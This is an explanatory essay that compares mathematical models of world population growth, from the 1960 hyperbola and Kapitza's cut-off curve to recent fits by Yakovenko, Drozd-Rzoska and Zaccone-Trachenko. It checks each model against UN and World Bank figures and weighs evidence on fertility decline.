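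The evidence that schooling for girls lowers fertility is stronger. Women who stay at school longer have fewer children almost everywhere, but their families may also differ in wealth or attitudes, so a fair comparison needs women who got more schooling for reasons unrelated to their families. *Does Female Schooling Reduce Fertility?* (Osili and Long, 2008) uses Nigeria's introduction of free primary education in 1976, which expanded schools much more in some regions than in others. The comparison suggests that each extra year of schooling reduced the number of children a woman had before age 25 by about 0.26.

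More schooling does not always lower fertility. In *The Effect of Female Education on Fertility and Infant Health* (2011), McCrary and Royer compared American women born just before and just after the cut-off dates for starting school. One group received more schooling than the other, but both had about the same number of children. An extra year of school probably matters less where nearly every girl already finishes primary school.

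Contraception helps couples have the number of children they want. In 1977, health workers in the Matlab district of Bangladesh began visiting women at home to offer contraceptives in about half of 141 villages. Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, found that fertility in those villages was about 15% lower than in the others by 1982, and that the difference lasted until 1996. This is good evidence that the visits lowered fertility, because the two groups of villages were otherwise similar. But fertility in Bangladesh as a whole fell by nearly half over those two decades, so home visits explain only part of the decline.

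The economist Lant Pritchett argued in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that the number of children women want affects fertility far more than access to contraceptives does. Differences in desired family size accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. Women may adjust their stated wishes to match the children they already have, which would exaggerate the figure. Pritchett used several measures to allow for this and reached much the same result.

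Higher income alone does not reduce births. When world energy prices rose in the 1970s, men's earnings increased sharply in the coal-mining areas of Appalachia. *Are Children "Normal"?* (Black et al., 2013) found that couples there had more children. But long-run economic growth also brings changes that reduce births. Women can earn more, so families give up more income when women spend time raising children, and better jobs for educated workers give parents a reason to pay for more schooling per child. In Bangladesh, fertility fell steeply while the country was still very poor, which suggests that these changes and new ideas about family size can spread without much prosperity.

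### China and the timing of the slowdown

Government policy had its greatest effect on the world figures in China. Most of the decline in Chinese fertility came before the government introduced the one-child policy nationwide in 1980, though many accounts credit that policy. The total fertility rate fell from nearly 6 in 1970 to less than 3 in 1979. During that decade officials pressed couples, often coercively, to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Schooling and child survival had also improved, so it is difficult to say how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

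According to China's official figures, births exceeded deaths by 2.6% of the population in 1970 and by 1.2% in 1980. The country then had about 22% of the world's people, so its slowdown alone reduced world growth by about 0.3 percentage points. World growth fell by about the same amount between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. Without China's slowdown, the world growth rate would probably have stayed above the curve's for a few more years. The date when world population left the curve therefore depended heavily on events in one country, which an equation for the whole world could not represent.

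Governments have found it harder to raise birth rates for long. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and its total fertility rate almost doubled to 3.7 the next year. The rate then fell as couples found other ways to avoid having children, and it was back to about 2 by the early 1980s.

Deliberate population control of the kind von Foerster and his colleagues proposed helped reduce births, particularly in China, but births also fell in countries that never set a population target. In most of the world, individual couples decided to have fewer children.

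### Did the world reach its resource limits?

Bradshaw and colleagues interpret the slowdown in terms of carrying capacity, the number of individuals that an environment can support indefinitely. They argue that fossil fuels and technology allowed humanity to exceed a sustainable population, and that this has changed the relationship between population size and growth. Bradshaw's co-authors include Paul Ehrlich, whose bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation.

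Their method uses only population totals. For each year from 1800 to 2023, they calculated the growth rate and plotted it against the population, then fitted straight lines of the form

growth rate = a + bN,

where N is population and a and b are constants. With b negative, this is Verhulst's logistic law, which ecologists call the Ricker model in this setting. With a at zero and b positive, it is the simple hyperbola.

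From 1800 to 1949, the growth rate rose by 0.33 to 0.46 percentage points for each additional billion people. Bradshaw and colleagues call this hyperbolic pattern "facilitation". The increase corresponds to a C of between about 220 and 300 billion, a range that includes the values Carter and Yakovenko found. There is no clear relationship between population and growth rate from 1950 to 1961. Since 1962, the growth rate has fallen by about 0.24 percentage points for each additional billion people, and this linear relationship accounts for 95% of the variation in growth rates over that period.

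The downward line reaches zero growth at a population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion, which Bradshaw and colleagues expect between 2067 and 2076. Those dates do not follow from the line, because a logistic population approaches its ceiling ever more slowly and never reaches it. Starting from 8.1 billion people in 2023, the fitted line gives about 10.6 billion in 2070, still more than a billion below the ceiling.

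Their estimate of a sustainable population is much lower, at about 2.5 billion. They base it on the point of fastest growth before 1950, which was 1.1% a year in 1929–30. But the world had only about 2.1 billion people in 1930, and their figure of 2.47 billion is closer to the population of 1949. There is also no general reason why the population size at which growth is fastest should be the size the Earth can sustain. Extending the upward line leads to a singularity, so it sets no upper limit on population.

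Bradshaw and colleagues support the lower figure with a calculation from the ecological footprint, which compares what people use with what nature can renew. Humanity now uses the equivalent of 1.7 Earths. Their target is half an Earth, so they divide today's population by 3.4 and get 2.35 billion. A target of one Earth would give 4.7 billion. The result also depends on how much each person consumes. They cite an earlier review of 94 estimates of the maximum population, which range from 650 million to 288 billion, with a median of 7.7 billion.

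The close fit after 1962 is weak evidence that crowding slowed growth. Population rose almost steadily throughout that period, so anything else that changed steadily, such as the share of girls in secondary school, would also correlate closely with the falling growth rate.

Demographers look at births and deaths separately, which provides the main answer to a simple resource-limit explanation. If food or water had run short, deaths would probably have risen. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves find that life expectancy rose throughout the slowdown while fertility fell. The timing also fits their argument poorly, because growth peaked in 1962, eight years before they estimate humanity began to use more than the Earth could renew.

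The regional pattern fits a transition to smaller families better than a shortage. Growth turned down around 1960 in Europe, North America, Latin America and eastern Asia, but not until 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. The poorest regions, where shortages do the most harm, changed last. Bradshaw and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in development driven by fossil fuels, an explanation close to the usual account of the demographic transition.

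They also suggest that resources could affect births less directly, because people who feel crowded, or who worry about competition and conflict, may decide to have fewer children before any real shortage occurs. This is plausible where housing is expensive, but the effect cannot be separated from those of schooling or women's wages using population totals. Their environmental warning does not depend on this explanation, since humanity could be using forests, soils and the atmosphere unsustainably even if scarcity had nothing to do with the fall in births.

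### World population in 2026

World population is now about 8.3 billion and grows by roughly 0.84%, or 70 million people, a year. The 1960 formula gives about 480 billion for 1 July 2026, four and a half months before the singularity date. DeGeurin reports that demographers in dozens of countries, from South Korea to much of western Europe, now worry about falling birth rates instead of overpopulation.

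In the central projection of the UN's latest edition, from 2024, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declines slightly, to 10.2 billion in 2100. Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, gives 2061 as the year population will pass 10 billion. According to the UN, one person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

The UN's projected population peak has become earlier and lower in successive editions of its forecasts, according to a comparison by Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with growth continuing. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 it projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. One reason is lower fertility in large countries, particularly China, whose population the UN expects to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million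 by 2100 (AP, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024).

Some researchers think the UN is still overestimating births. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) covers an analysis concluding that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of this year, for the first time in history. Blizovsky treats the change as already under way.

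The claim that world fertility is below replacement is plausible but difficult to confirm. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries. Worldwide it is closer to 2.2, because more girls die before adulthood in poor countries and because some parents abort female foetuses. The UN's estimate of world fertility is also about 2.2, so even a small overcount of births would put the true figure below replacement. Many of the countries with the highest fertility do not register all births, so researchers estimate their numbers from surveys.

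Even if the claim is correct, the population would not start shrinking immediately, because the world still has many young adults and relatively few old people. About 130 million babies are born each year, while just over 60 million people die.

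## How did Kapitza's model remove the infinity?

The 1960 formula has no term that could slow growth, so it could not describe how population changed after the early 1970s. In the 1990s the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza added one constant to it. On his curve, growth speeds up for thousands of years, as on the hyperbola, and then slows until the population levels off. Kapitza came to the subject through the Club of Rome, the group that commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss nuclear weapons. In *Global Population Blow-Up and After* (2006), he recalls concluding from debates on nuclear war that population growth was the most pressing global problem.

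Kapitza wanted to treat humanity as one system and describe world population without following births, deaths or countries, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. He assumed that growth is "self-similar", meaning it follows the same proportions at every scale of time. On a simple hyperbola, population rises by about 1% whenever the time remaining before the singularity falls by 1%, whether 10,000 years remain or 100. Exponential growth is not self-similar, because its fixed doubling time sets a scale. Kapitza argued that self-similar growth must break down once changes that used to take many generations take no longer than a human life.

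### Adding the cut-off time

On the simple hyperbola N = C/(t0 − t), the number of people added each year is

dN/dt = C/(t0 − t)².

This becomes infinite at t0 because the denominator falls to zero. Kapitza adds the square of a cut-off time, τ:

dN/dt = C/((T1 − t)² + τ²).

T1 replaces the singularity date, but nothing becomes infinite in that year. The denominator never falls below τ², so the yearly increase peaks at C/τ² in T1 and then declines at the same pace as it rose.

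To find the population, let x = (T1 − t)/τ, which is the time left until T1 in units of τ. The yearly increase is then (C/τ²)/(1 + x²). The derivative of arccot x is −1/(1 + x²), and x falls by 1/τ every year, so integration gives

N = (C/τ) arccot((T1 − t)/τ).

The arccotangent of x is the angle, in radians, whose cotangent is x. When x is large, the angle is close to 1/x, so the formula reduces to the simple hyperbola C/(T1 − t). The angle is π/2 in the year T1 and approaches π long afterwards, so the population levels off at πC/τ, twice its size in T1.

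In 1996 Kapitza set C at 186 billion, T1 at 2007 and τ at 42 years. For 1960, x is 47/42, or 1.12, and the angle is 0.729. Multiplying the angle by C/τ, which is 4.43 billion, gives 3.2 billion people. With the same constants, population growth peaks at 105 million people a year in 2007, and the population has a ceiling of 13.9 billion.

C is close to its 1960 value, but T1 is twenty years earlier than von Foerster's singularity date because the cut-off lowers the curve for decades before T1. Without the cut-off, the same C and T1 would give almost 4 billion people in 1960. The underlying hyperbola therefore needs an earlier singularity date for the model to match the actual population.

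Written this way, growth seems to depend on the calendar. Kapitza showed that one can eliminate the date and obtain an equivalent law in which growth depends only on population:

dN/dt = (C/τ²) sin²(τN/C).

While N is small, the sine is close to τN/C and the right-hand side is close to N²/C, which is the growth law of the simple hyperbola. The yearly increase is greatest when N is half the ceiling and falls to zero when N reaches it. Verhulst's logistic curve shares both features, but its early growth is exponential.

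### Comparing the curve with the record

By 2006 Kapitza had revised the constants to C = 173 billion, T1 = 2000 and τ = 45 years. The table compares both versions with the UN's current estimates.

| Year | 1996 constants (billions) | 2006 constants (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 2.49 |
| 1960 | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.76 | 3.78 | 3.69 |
| 1990 | 5.25 | 5.20 | 5.33 |
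| 2000 | 6.22 | 6.04 | 6.17 |
| 2010 | 7.27 | 6.88 | 7.02 |
| 2020 | 8.29 | 7.65 | 7.89 |
| 2026 | 8.84 | 8.05 | 8.3 |

Kapitza's model forecast total population much better than the hyperbola did. The 1996 curve reaches 7.0 billion in 2007, when about 6.8 billion people were alive, and is 6% too high in 2026. The 2006 curve is 3% too low in 2026. It gives 10.2 billion for 2084, when the UN expects population to peak at just under 10.3 billion. After that, Kapitza's curve keeps rising towards 12 billion, while the UN expects a slow decline.

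The curve fits the yearly increase much worse, although its equation directly describes that quantity. The actual increase fell from about 92 million a year in the late 1980s to 83 million in the late 1990s, while the 1996 curve rises from 87 million to 100 million. Over the two decades after 2000, the curve averages 103 million a year, about 17 million too many. The yearly increase had therefore already peaked when Kapitza published his forecast of a peak in 2007, although he wrote in 1996 that the annual addition was approaching 100 million.

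In the model, the percentage growth rate peaks at T1 − 0.43τ, before the yearly increase does. With the 1996 constants, this peak comes in 1989, at 1.7% a year, but the real rate peaked at over 2% in the early 1960s. Kapitza handles the discrepancy by excluding what he calls a short period of post-war growth between 1950 and 1970. But that period includes the real peak, which a theory of how accelerating growth ends should explain.

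Moving T1 to 2000 lowered the peak increase to 86 million people a year, close to the true figure for that time, but the peak still came about a decade too late. By the sine formula, the yearly increase should peak when population reaches half its ceiling. World population was a little over 5 billion at the real peak, which would imply a ceiling of about 10 billion. Kapitza listed a variant with that ceiling, but it gives only 4.7 billion people in 1990, 12% too few. None of his variants gets both the totals and the timing right.

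The model's population ceiling fell with each revision, from 15 billion in Kapitza's *A mathematical model for global population growth* (1992) to about 14 billion in 1996 and 12 billion in 2006. In a later essay, Kapitza gave a range of 10 to 12 billion and noted that the latest UN forecast for 2300 was only about 9 billion.

One reason for the changes is that population figures up to the 1990s did little to narrow down the ceiling. Five of the seven variants that Kapitza compares give between 5.2 and 5.3 billion people in 1990, yet their ceilings range from 12 to 25 billion. Combining a shorter cut-off time with a later T1 barely alters the past population figures but greatly changes the ceiling. The curve therefore could not have given a reliable ceiling before the slowdown was well under way.

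### Yakovenko's objection

The 1/N plot tests Kapitza's formula separately, using data from the centuries before the slowdown. If the formula is right, the points should at first approach a straight line that reaches zero in T1. Yakovenko finds that the line for the years after 1700 reaches zero in 2030, and argues that neither of Kapitza's values for T1, 2007 and 2000, is compatible with it. In his view, Kapitza missed the contradiction because he never drew the plot. Yakovenko also notes that Kapitza moved T1 to 2000 only after the yearly increase in population had begun to fall.

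Yakovenko's date of 2030 is not conclusive by itself because it depends partly on his assumption about how growth ends, but a simpler check supports it. Kapitza lists world population as 907 million in 1800 and 1,617 million in 1900. A straight line through the reciprocals of those figures reaches zero in about 2028. The same calculation gives 2015 with values from Kapitza's 1996 curve and 2010 with values from his 2006 curve, so both curves accelerate too early.

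Population grew by about 54% between 1900 and 1950, while the 1996 curve gives 70%. Between 1950 and 1990 population grew by 114%, while the curve gives 87%. Actual growth stayed closer to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 2020s, then surged after the Second World War and later slowed more abruptly than the arccotangent allows. Because τ sets both how early growth departs from the hyperbola and how gradually it slows, no single value of τ can reproduce this pattern.

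Yakovenko found that the arccotangent function, with T1 at 2030 and τ at 40 years, closely fits the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1700. Carbon dioxide stays there for centuries, so its level can keep rising even as emissions decline, which is the behaviour the function describes. Population, by contrast, can fall once deaths outnumber births.

### The first humans and the periods of history

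Kapitza also wanted to repair the other end of the curve, where the 1960 equation puts a hypothetical Adam 200 billion years in the past. He assumed that the earliest human population grew by at least one person in each period of τ years:

dN/dt = N²/C + 1/τ.

With the extra term, growth no longer approaches zero as N becomes small, so the population reaches zero at a definite time in the past, (π/2)√(Cτ) years before T1, or about 4.4 million years ago. Growth is almost linear for the first 2.8 million years, reaching about 100,000 early humans 1.6 million years ago. After that, the N² term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic.

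Kapitza considered these results a success. Anthropologists at the time dated the separation of the human line from the apes to about 4.5 million years ago, and the palaeontologist Yves Coppens had estimated for him that the first toolmakers numbered 100,000. Constants fitted to modern data came strikingly close to these figures, but the cut-off at the beginning of human history did not have to equal the one at the end. Kapitza says that two values were possible and that he used one because it gave a plausible date. Using a generation of 20 years in the early equation would move the origin to 3 million years ago. Most researchers now place the separation at 6 million years ago or more.

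The model also led Kapitza to a theory of historical time. If population follows a hyperbola, the total number of years lived by all people while the time remaining falls from s1 to s2 is C ln(s1/s2), which depends only on the ratio of s1 to s2. Kapitza assumed an average life of 21 years, half of τ, so about 9 billion people live and die whenever the time remaining shrinks by a factor of 2.72. By this count, about 100 billion people have ever lived, half of them before about 9000 BC.

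Kapitza then divided the past 1.6 million years into eleven periods, each about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, with 9 billion people living during each. The first, in the early Stone Age, lasted a million years.

| Period | Begins | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Neolithic | 9000 BC | 7,000 |
| Ancient world | 2000 BC | 2,500 |
| Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1,000 |
| Modern history | 1500 | 340 |
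| Recent history | 1840 | 125 |
| Demographic transition up to T1 | 1965 | 42 |

According to Kapitza, the time since each period ended is about half the period's length. The Middle Ages, for example, lasted a thousand years and ended 500 years ago. The periods cannot keep getting shorter, because no period of history can be much shorter than a human lifetime, and by his account they have now reached that limit.

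The shrinking numbers follow from the hyperbola, but their match with real historical periods is weak evidence. Historians choose where periods begin, and they divide recent centuries more finely because they know more about them. The year 1840 is not a conventional boundary, and if modern history ended with the French Revolution in 1789 instead, it would have lasted 289 years and recent history 176, a ratio of 1.6 rather than 2.7. Kapitza cautioned that scholars define these periods by technological and social changes, which are less objective than population.

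### Information instead of food

Kapitza explains the N² in his equation by the exchange of information. He uses the word broadly, for technology, customs, religion, art and science. Parents and teachers pass information on to the next generation, and trade and migration carry it between regions. A population twice as large has about four times as many pairs of people who could exchange information. Kapitza compares this with a gas, in which the combined effect of the forces between molecules depends on the square of the density.

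Karev's objection to counting pairs applies to Kapitza's model. Kapitza's answer is that information spreads in a chain reaction, which is close to Kremer's view. But researchers can test Kremer's assumptions about food and invention separately, whereas Kapitza combines economic, biological and cultural influences in a single interaction term without measuring any of them.

Kapitza openly called his theory "phenomenological", a physicist's word for a law that summarises what happens without deriving it from causes. In *On the theory of global population growth* (2010), he still used the term and added that the theory's conclusions should take economics and genetics into account.

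Kapitza interpreted one number, K = √(C/τ), or about 67,000 people, as the natural size of a coherent human group. On the N² law, a population of that size adds one person every τ years. Golosovsky notes that, paradoxically, any such group should then eventually grow into a civilisation of billions. Beavers also live in colonies and reshape the landscape, yet they have not done so. The number must therefore depend on something particular to humans, which the equation does not identify. Golosovsky suggests that it reflects how rarely anyone makes a major technological breakthrough.

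Kapitza's most controversial claim, which he called the "population imperative," was that scarce resources had nothing to do with the slowdown. He argued that people had always found new land or better techniques when they needed them, and that growth was now ending for internal reasons. He pointed out that India had about thirty times as many people as Argentina on an area only 30% larger, and he thought Argentina could feed the whole world if it farmed to the limit. He concluded that humanity had reached its intellectual and even ethical limits well before any material ones.

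People ate better and lived longer while growth slowed, which supports his claim about food. But his equation is not evidence for the claim, because he left resources out of it from the start. Kobelev and Nugaeva, in *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?*, criticise it for having no variables for outside influences, such as food or climate, or for internal ones. They generalise the equation and change how it behaves after T1. One setting reduces population to 1.5 billion by 2107, and another raises it to 150 billion by the year 3000. These illustrative futures show that past hyperbolic growth is compatible with a plateau, a collapse or further growth.

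Because his model left out the causes of growth, Kapitza also underrated the effect of human choices. He doubted that governments could do much to change the overall pattern of growth, but China's fertility decline in the 1970s, which officials pushed hard for, was large enough to visibly lower the world growth rate.

### What sets the cut-off?

Kapitza identified τ with the length of a human life. This explains why the hyperbola could not last until its singularity, since people need years to grow up and have children. But world growth began to slow four decades before this limit would have applied. A population growing as fast as the Hutterites could have matched the 1960 curve's growth rate until 2002.

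Kapitza fitted τ to the population figures rather than measuring it from human lives, and his variants use values from 20 to 55 years. τ stays constant throughout four million years, although world life expectancy has risen by more than half since 1950. The constant describes how wide the transition is. The closest Kapitza comes to giving a cause is a remark that education now takes 20 to 30 years and delays having children. That agrees with much of the research on schooling and fertility, but neither schooling nor births appear in the equation.

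Golosovsky reaches a similar conclusion after comparing Kapitza's curve with models that include causes. He calls the curve the "most insightful empirical approach", but says it "can't be easily justified" and leaves the reasons for the peak and the plateau unclear. The other models differ mainly in what stops the acceleration.

| Model | What stops the acceleration | Long-run population | Main failure |
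|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitza | The cut-off time | Constant | Growth peaks too late |
| Rising carrying capacity | People cannot reproduce any faster | Grows exponentially | Growth never slows |
| Economic surplus | Extra surplus raises growth less and less | Grows exponentially | Growth never slows |
| Surplus and literacy | Literate populations have fewer children | Constant | Economic growth should not have slowed |

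The economic-surplus model is Golosovsky's extension of the equations that Korotayev and Malkov used. It matches the growth rate well until population reaches about 2 billion. But with his constants, growth can never exceed 1.3% a year, so the model reproduces neither the post-war surge nor the slowdown.

The literacy model, which Korotayev and Malkov developed with Daria Khaltourina, is the only one of the four that produces a slowdown from a measurable cause. It multiplies population growth by 1 − l, where l is the literate share of the population, so growth stops when everyone can read. Literacy spreads faster as the surplus increases. Researchers can compare each of these links with data, which they cannot do with Kapitza's cut-off. Golosovsky objects that the surplus keeps growing exponentially in the model, whereas its real growth rate peaked at about 4% a year in the 1960s and then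 fell, along with the population growth rate.

Golosovsky infers from this coincidence that the world went through a phase transition between 1960 and 1970, an abrupt change of state like the freezing of water. He also cites the sharp rise in European integration and other measures of globalisation in the same decade. The suggestion is interesting but loose. China's recovery from famine made the peak in population growth sharper, and the European Common Market began with a treaty in 1957, for reasons unrelated to family size. He also does not specify which quantity drives the transition or how the two states differ, so his proposal does not yet give a curve to compare with Kapitza's.

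## Do curves fitted since the slowdown forecast any better?

Three recent papers extend the 1960 approach with data that include more than fifty years of slowing growth. Their formulas give similar populations for the recent past but different forecasts. For 2062, one gives 5.8 billion people and the other two give more than 11 billion. The UN, which projects births and deaths by age and country, expects about 10 billion.

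### A peak in 2030

Yakovenko turns the singularity into a peak. In the simple hyperbola N = C/s, he replaces s, the time remaining, with the square root of s² + τ²:

N = C/√(s² + τ²).

When the cut-off time τ is 32 years and the time remaining, s, is 200 years, √(s² + τ²) is about 202.5 years, so the curve is almost the original hyperbola. At s = 0 the square root is still 32 years, so the population stays finite. After that, s is negative but s² increases again, so the square root grows and the population falls.

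Kapitza put s² + τ² into the formula for the yearly increase, so on his curve the increase peaks and population levels off. Yakovenko applied the cut-off to population itself, so on his curve population peaks and then declines. Physicists call this an "avoided crossing", because 1/N approaches zero and then rises again without reaching it.

The full version replaces the simple hyperbola with Yakovenko's curve after 1700 and has four free constants. He fitted it to estimates from 1700 to 2023, using World Bank figures for recent decades. On this curve, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to about 5.8 billion by 2062. The table compares the full formula's values for 1 July of each year with the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

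| Year | Yakovenko's curve (billions) | World Bank (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.27 | 3.02 | +8% |
| 1980 | 4.33 | 4.44 | −2% |
| 2000 | 5.97 | 6.16 | −3% |
| 2020 | 7.88 | 7.85 | Under 1% |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 8.06 | 0 |
| 2025 | 8.15 | 8.22 | −1% |

The curve matches his data almost exactly in 2023, the last year they cover. Over the next two years the curve adds 86 million people, but the world added 152 million. At that pace, the World Bank's total passed 8.23 billion around September 2025. The UN's mid-2025 figure was already 8.232 billion (StatisticsTimes, 2025). The two series differ by only about 0.2%, and in both, population passed the curve's predicted maximum more than four years early and is still rising.

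A peak in 2030 would also require births and deaths to become equal within four years, although there are now about twice as many births as deaths. The decline after 2030 is even less plausible. Falling to 5.8 billion by 2062 would mean losing an average of 75 million people a year. Just over 60 million people die each year now, which would be too few even if nobody had children. Deaths will rise as the world's population ages, but births would still have to fall to a small fraction of today's number, or death rates would have to rise sharply.

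The data contain no evidence for such a decline, because world population has not fallen for any long period since 1700. The predicted decline comes from the square root in the formula, which makes the years after the peak nearly a mirror image of the years before it. The formula therefore gives about the same population for 2062 as for 1998. Much later, the full formula levels off at 443 million people, fewer than in 1700.

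Yakovenko attributes the turn to a natural limit on growth. In the simple version of his formula, the growth rate is s/(s² + τ²), which can never exceed 1/(2τ), or about 1.6% a year. He notes that 2τ is 64 years, comparable to a human life, and argues that growth cannot accelerate beyond this limit. But the world's population grew by more than 2% a year in the early 1960s. His formula also puts the fastest growth in 1998, some 35 years too late, so it shares the main fault of Kapitza's curve.

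He also writes the model as a law of growth:

dN/dt = (N² cos φ)/C.

The angle φ starts near zero, where its cosine is about 1 and growth is hyperbolic. It rises to 90 degrees when population peaks, where its cosine is zero, and population declines after that. Yakovenko links φ to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. With his constants, population would stop growing when the concentration reaches about 442 parts per million, but he gives no reason why births should equal deaths at that level. The fitted cut-off times are also 32 years for population and 40 for carbon dioxide, although they should be the same under the equation.

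Yakovenko allows that the decline might begin a decade or two later, and says this would not change his main findings. But a later decline would contradict his formula, which matches the figures after 2000 only with an early singularity date. Some economists also expect the population to peak earlier than the UN does. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project a peak of 9 billion in 2056, which is 26 years after Yakovenko's but earlier than the UN's peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

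### Growth counted from 1919

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, analyse the growth rate instead of the population. On a general hyperbola the growth rate is k/s, where k is the exponent and s is the time left until the singularity. Its reciprocal, s/k, plotted against time, is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date, and the slope gives k. This method doesn't require choosing the date in advance, as the 1960 graph did, or the exponent, as the plot of 1/N does.

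However, growth rates magnify errors in the population estimates. If two estimates fifty years apart show growth of 10%, and each could be wrong by 5%, the true growth could be anything from nothing to about 20%. Drozd-Rzoska and her co-authors therefore combined estimates from several sources, discarded outliers and repeatedly smoothed the rest to get 206 points from 10,000 BCE to 2024. Smoothing makes patterns easier to see, but neighbouring points are no longer independent, so a neat line through them is weaker evidence than it looks.

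They find that growth sped up and levelled off several times. From about 1100 to 1680, for example, the growth rate was roughly constant. From then until about 1966, population followed a simple hyperbola with a singularity in 2026. Since 1966 it has followed

N = A(t − 1919)^1.1,

where A is a constant. The growth rate is now 1.1/(t − 1919), so it depends on the years since a past date instead of the years left until a future one. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues call this "reversed criticality". Each of the two curves has three constants, and the year of the switch is a seventh.

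With A set to match the 1970 population, the formula stays within about 1% of the World Bank's totals up to 2025. But an exponent of 1.1 is close to 1, which would give a straight line, so the close fit mostly reflects the world having added a similar number of people every year for decades.

The formula gives a population of zero in 1919, when nearly 2 billion people were alive, so the year has no clear meaning. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues mention the end of the First World War and the invention of the electronic feedback circuit, but accept that the date may be accidental. Their two curves also join badly in 1966, when the hyperbola gives growth of 1.7% a year and the later curve gives 2.3%. The actual rate was about 2.1%.

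Under this formula, population never peaks. It reaches about 11.4 billion in 2062 and nearly 15 billion in 2100, and the number of people added each year keeps rising slowly. The actual number added each year has fallen since the late 1980s, to about 75 million. The formula gives about 85 million for 2025, so its totals will soon be too high unless growth picks up.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues propose population as a model for the growth of AI, and conclude that "generic constraints" will prevent a singularity in both. But they don't measure any constraints, and they identified the 1966 switch using data from the decades after it. Their method could not have been used in 1960 to predict the switch, and it doesn't show when or whether one will happen in AI.

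### One equation for every kind of growth

Both of those papers use separate formulas for different periods. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, look for a single equation behind all of them. They adapted one from their work on how glass responds to a disturbance:

dN/dt = (N/τ) e^(KN).

Here N is population as a multiple of its size at the start of a period, and τ is a time constant, not a cut-off. If K is zero, growth is exponential. If K is positive, the growth rate rises with population and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. If K is negative, growth slows as population rises.

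When KN is small, e^(KN) is close to 1 + KN, and the equation becomes

dN/dt = N/τ + KN²/τ.

This is Verhulst's logistic law if K is negative, and the N² term produces a hyperbola if K is positive. Zaccone and Trachenko therefore call their equation the most general model of population growth. That claim is too strong, because almost any smooth relation between population and growth rate reduces to a constant plus a term proportional to N when the effect of N is small. The simple hyperbola also appears only when KN is too large for the approximation to hold.

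The values of the equation's two constants change from one period to the next. Zaccone and Trachenko chose K to match curves that other researchers had fitted to the population record.

| Period | K | τ (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution to the Second World War | 0.062 | 160 |
| 1929–1978 | 0.072 | 58.6 |
| Since 1970 | −0.032 | 72.7 |

Zaccone told Spalding, in *Seen Reports That The Global Population Is Set To Halve By 2064?*, that K combines resources, technology, fertility, pandemics and other influences and "does not correspond to a single measurable quantity". The equation does not determine when K will change. With the constants for 1929–1978, it gives an infinite population in 2053. Growth slowed instead, and Zaccone and Trachenko gave K a new value to account for this.

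With K at its present value of −0.032, the equation describes the slowdown poorly. Its growth rate falls only from 1.33% a year in 1970 to 1.28% now, while the real rate fell from about 2.1% to 0.9%. It gives 7.6 billion people in 2025, which is 8% too few, and about 12 billion in 2062. Zaccone and Trachenko extend the curve to 73.9 billion in 2260, which they call unsustainable.

### The population halved by 2064

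Zaccone and Trachenko's best-known result assumes instead that a war, a pandemic or a climate disaster suddenly reduces the Earth's carrying capacity to 2 billion people. They multiply the growth rate by (1 − N/M), where N is the population and M is the carrying capacity, both in billions. With 8.2 billion people alive, this factor is −3.1, which turns growth of about 1.3% a year into a decline of 4%, or roughly 325 million people in the first year. That is about five times the number who now die annually.

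Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* is typical of the headlines, but the article quotes Zaccone as calling the result "not a forecast, but rather an illustrative mathematical scenario". He told Spalding it was better understood as a "stress test" and that he did not consider it the most likely outcome. The paper's wording contributed to the confusion. Its abstract lists the halving among the model's "predictions for future scenarios", and its conclusion says that the equation "predicts a catastrophic decline" if the crisis happens today. As in 1960, the authors stated a condition that was easy to leave out of a headline.

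The date is also doubtful. The abstract gives 2064, but the paper puts the loss of 4 billion people at 29 years. With the printed constants, a crisis that began in 2025 would halve the population in about 30 years, around 2055. There is a similar discrepancy in the runaway scenario, where Gizmodo gives 2078 for the singularity but the earlier version of the paper gives 2053.

The outcome depends mainly on the assumed capacity. If it were 4 billion instead of 2 billion, the population would take more than two centuries to halve under the same equation. If it were 7.7 billion, the median of the published estimates that Bradshaw and colleagues cite, the population would fall by only about 6%. The scenario therefore shows what would happen if the world suddenly lost three-quarters of its capacity, but not how likely that loss is.

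| Model | Free constants | Data | 2025 figure against the World Bank's | Population in 2062 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 4 | Estimates for 1700–2023 | 1% too low | 5.8 |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues | 7, of which 3 describe growth since 1966 | 206 smoothed points to 2024 | Less than 1% too low | 11.4 |
| Zaccone and Trachenko, current trend | 2 for each period | Curves fitted to earlier estimates | 8% too low | 12.1 |

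### How the UN projects population

The UN starts from the people already alive. For each country, demographers take the number of women aged 20 to 24, say, and use death and migration rates to estimate how many will be aged 25 to 29 five years later. They do the same for every other age group and for men. They multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age to get the number of babies, who form the new youngest group. Then they repeat the calculation for the next period and add up the countries.

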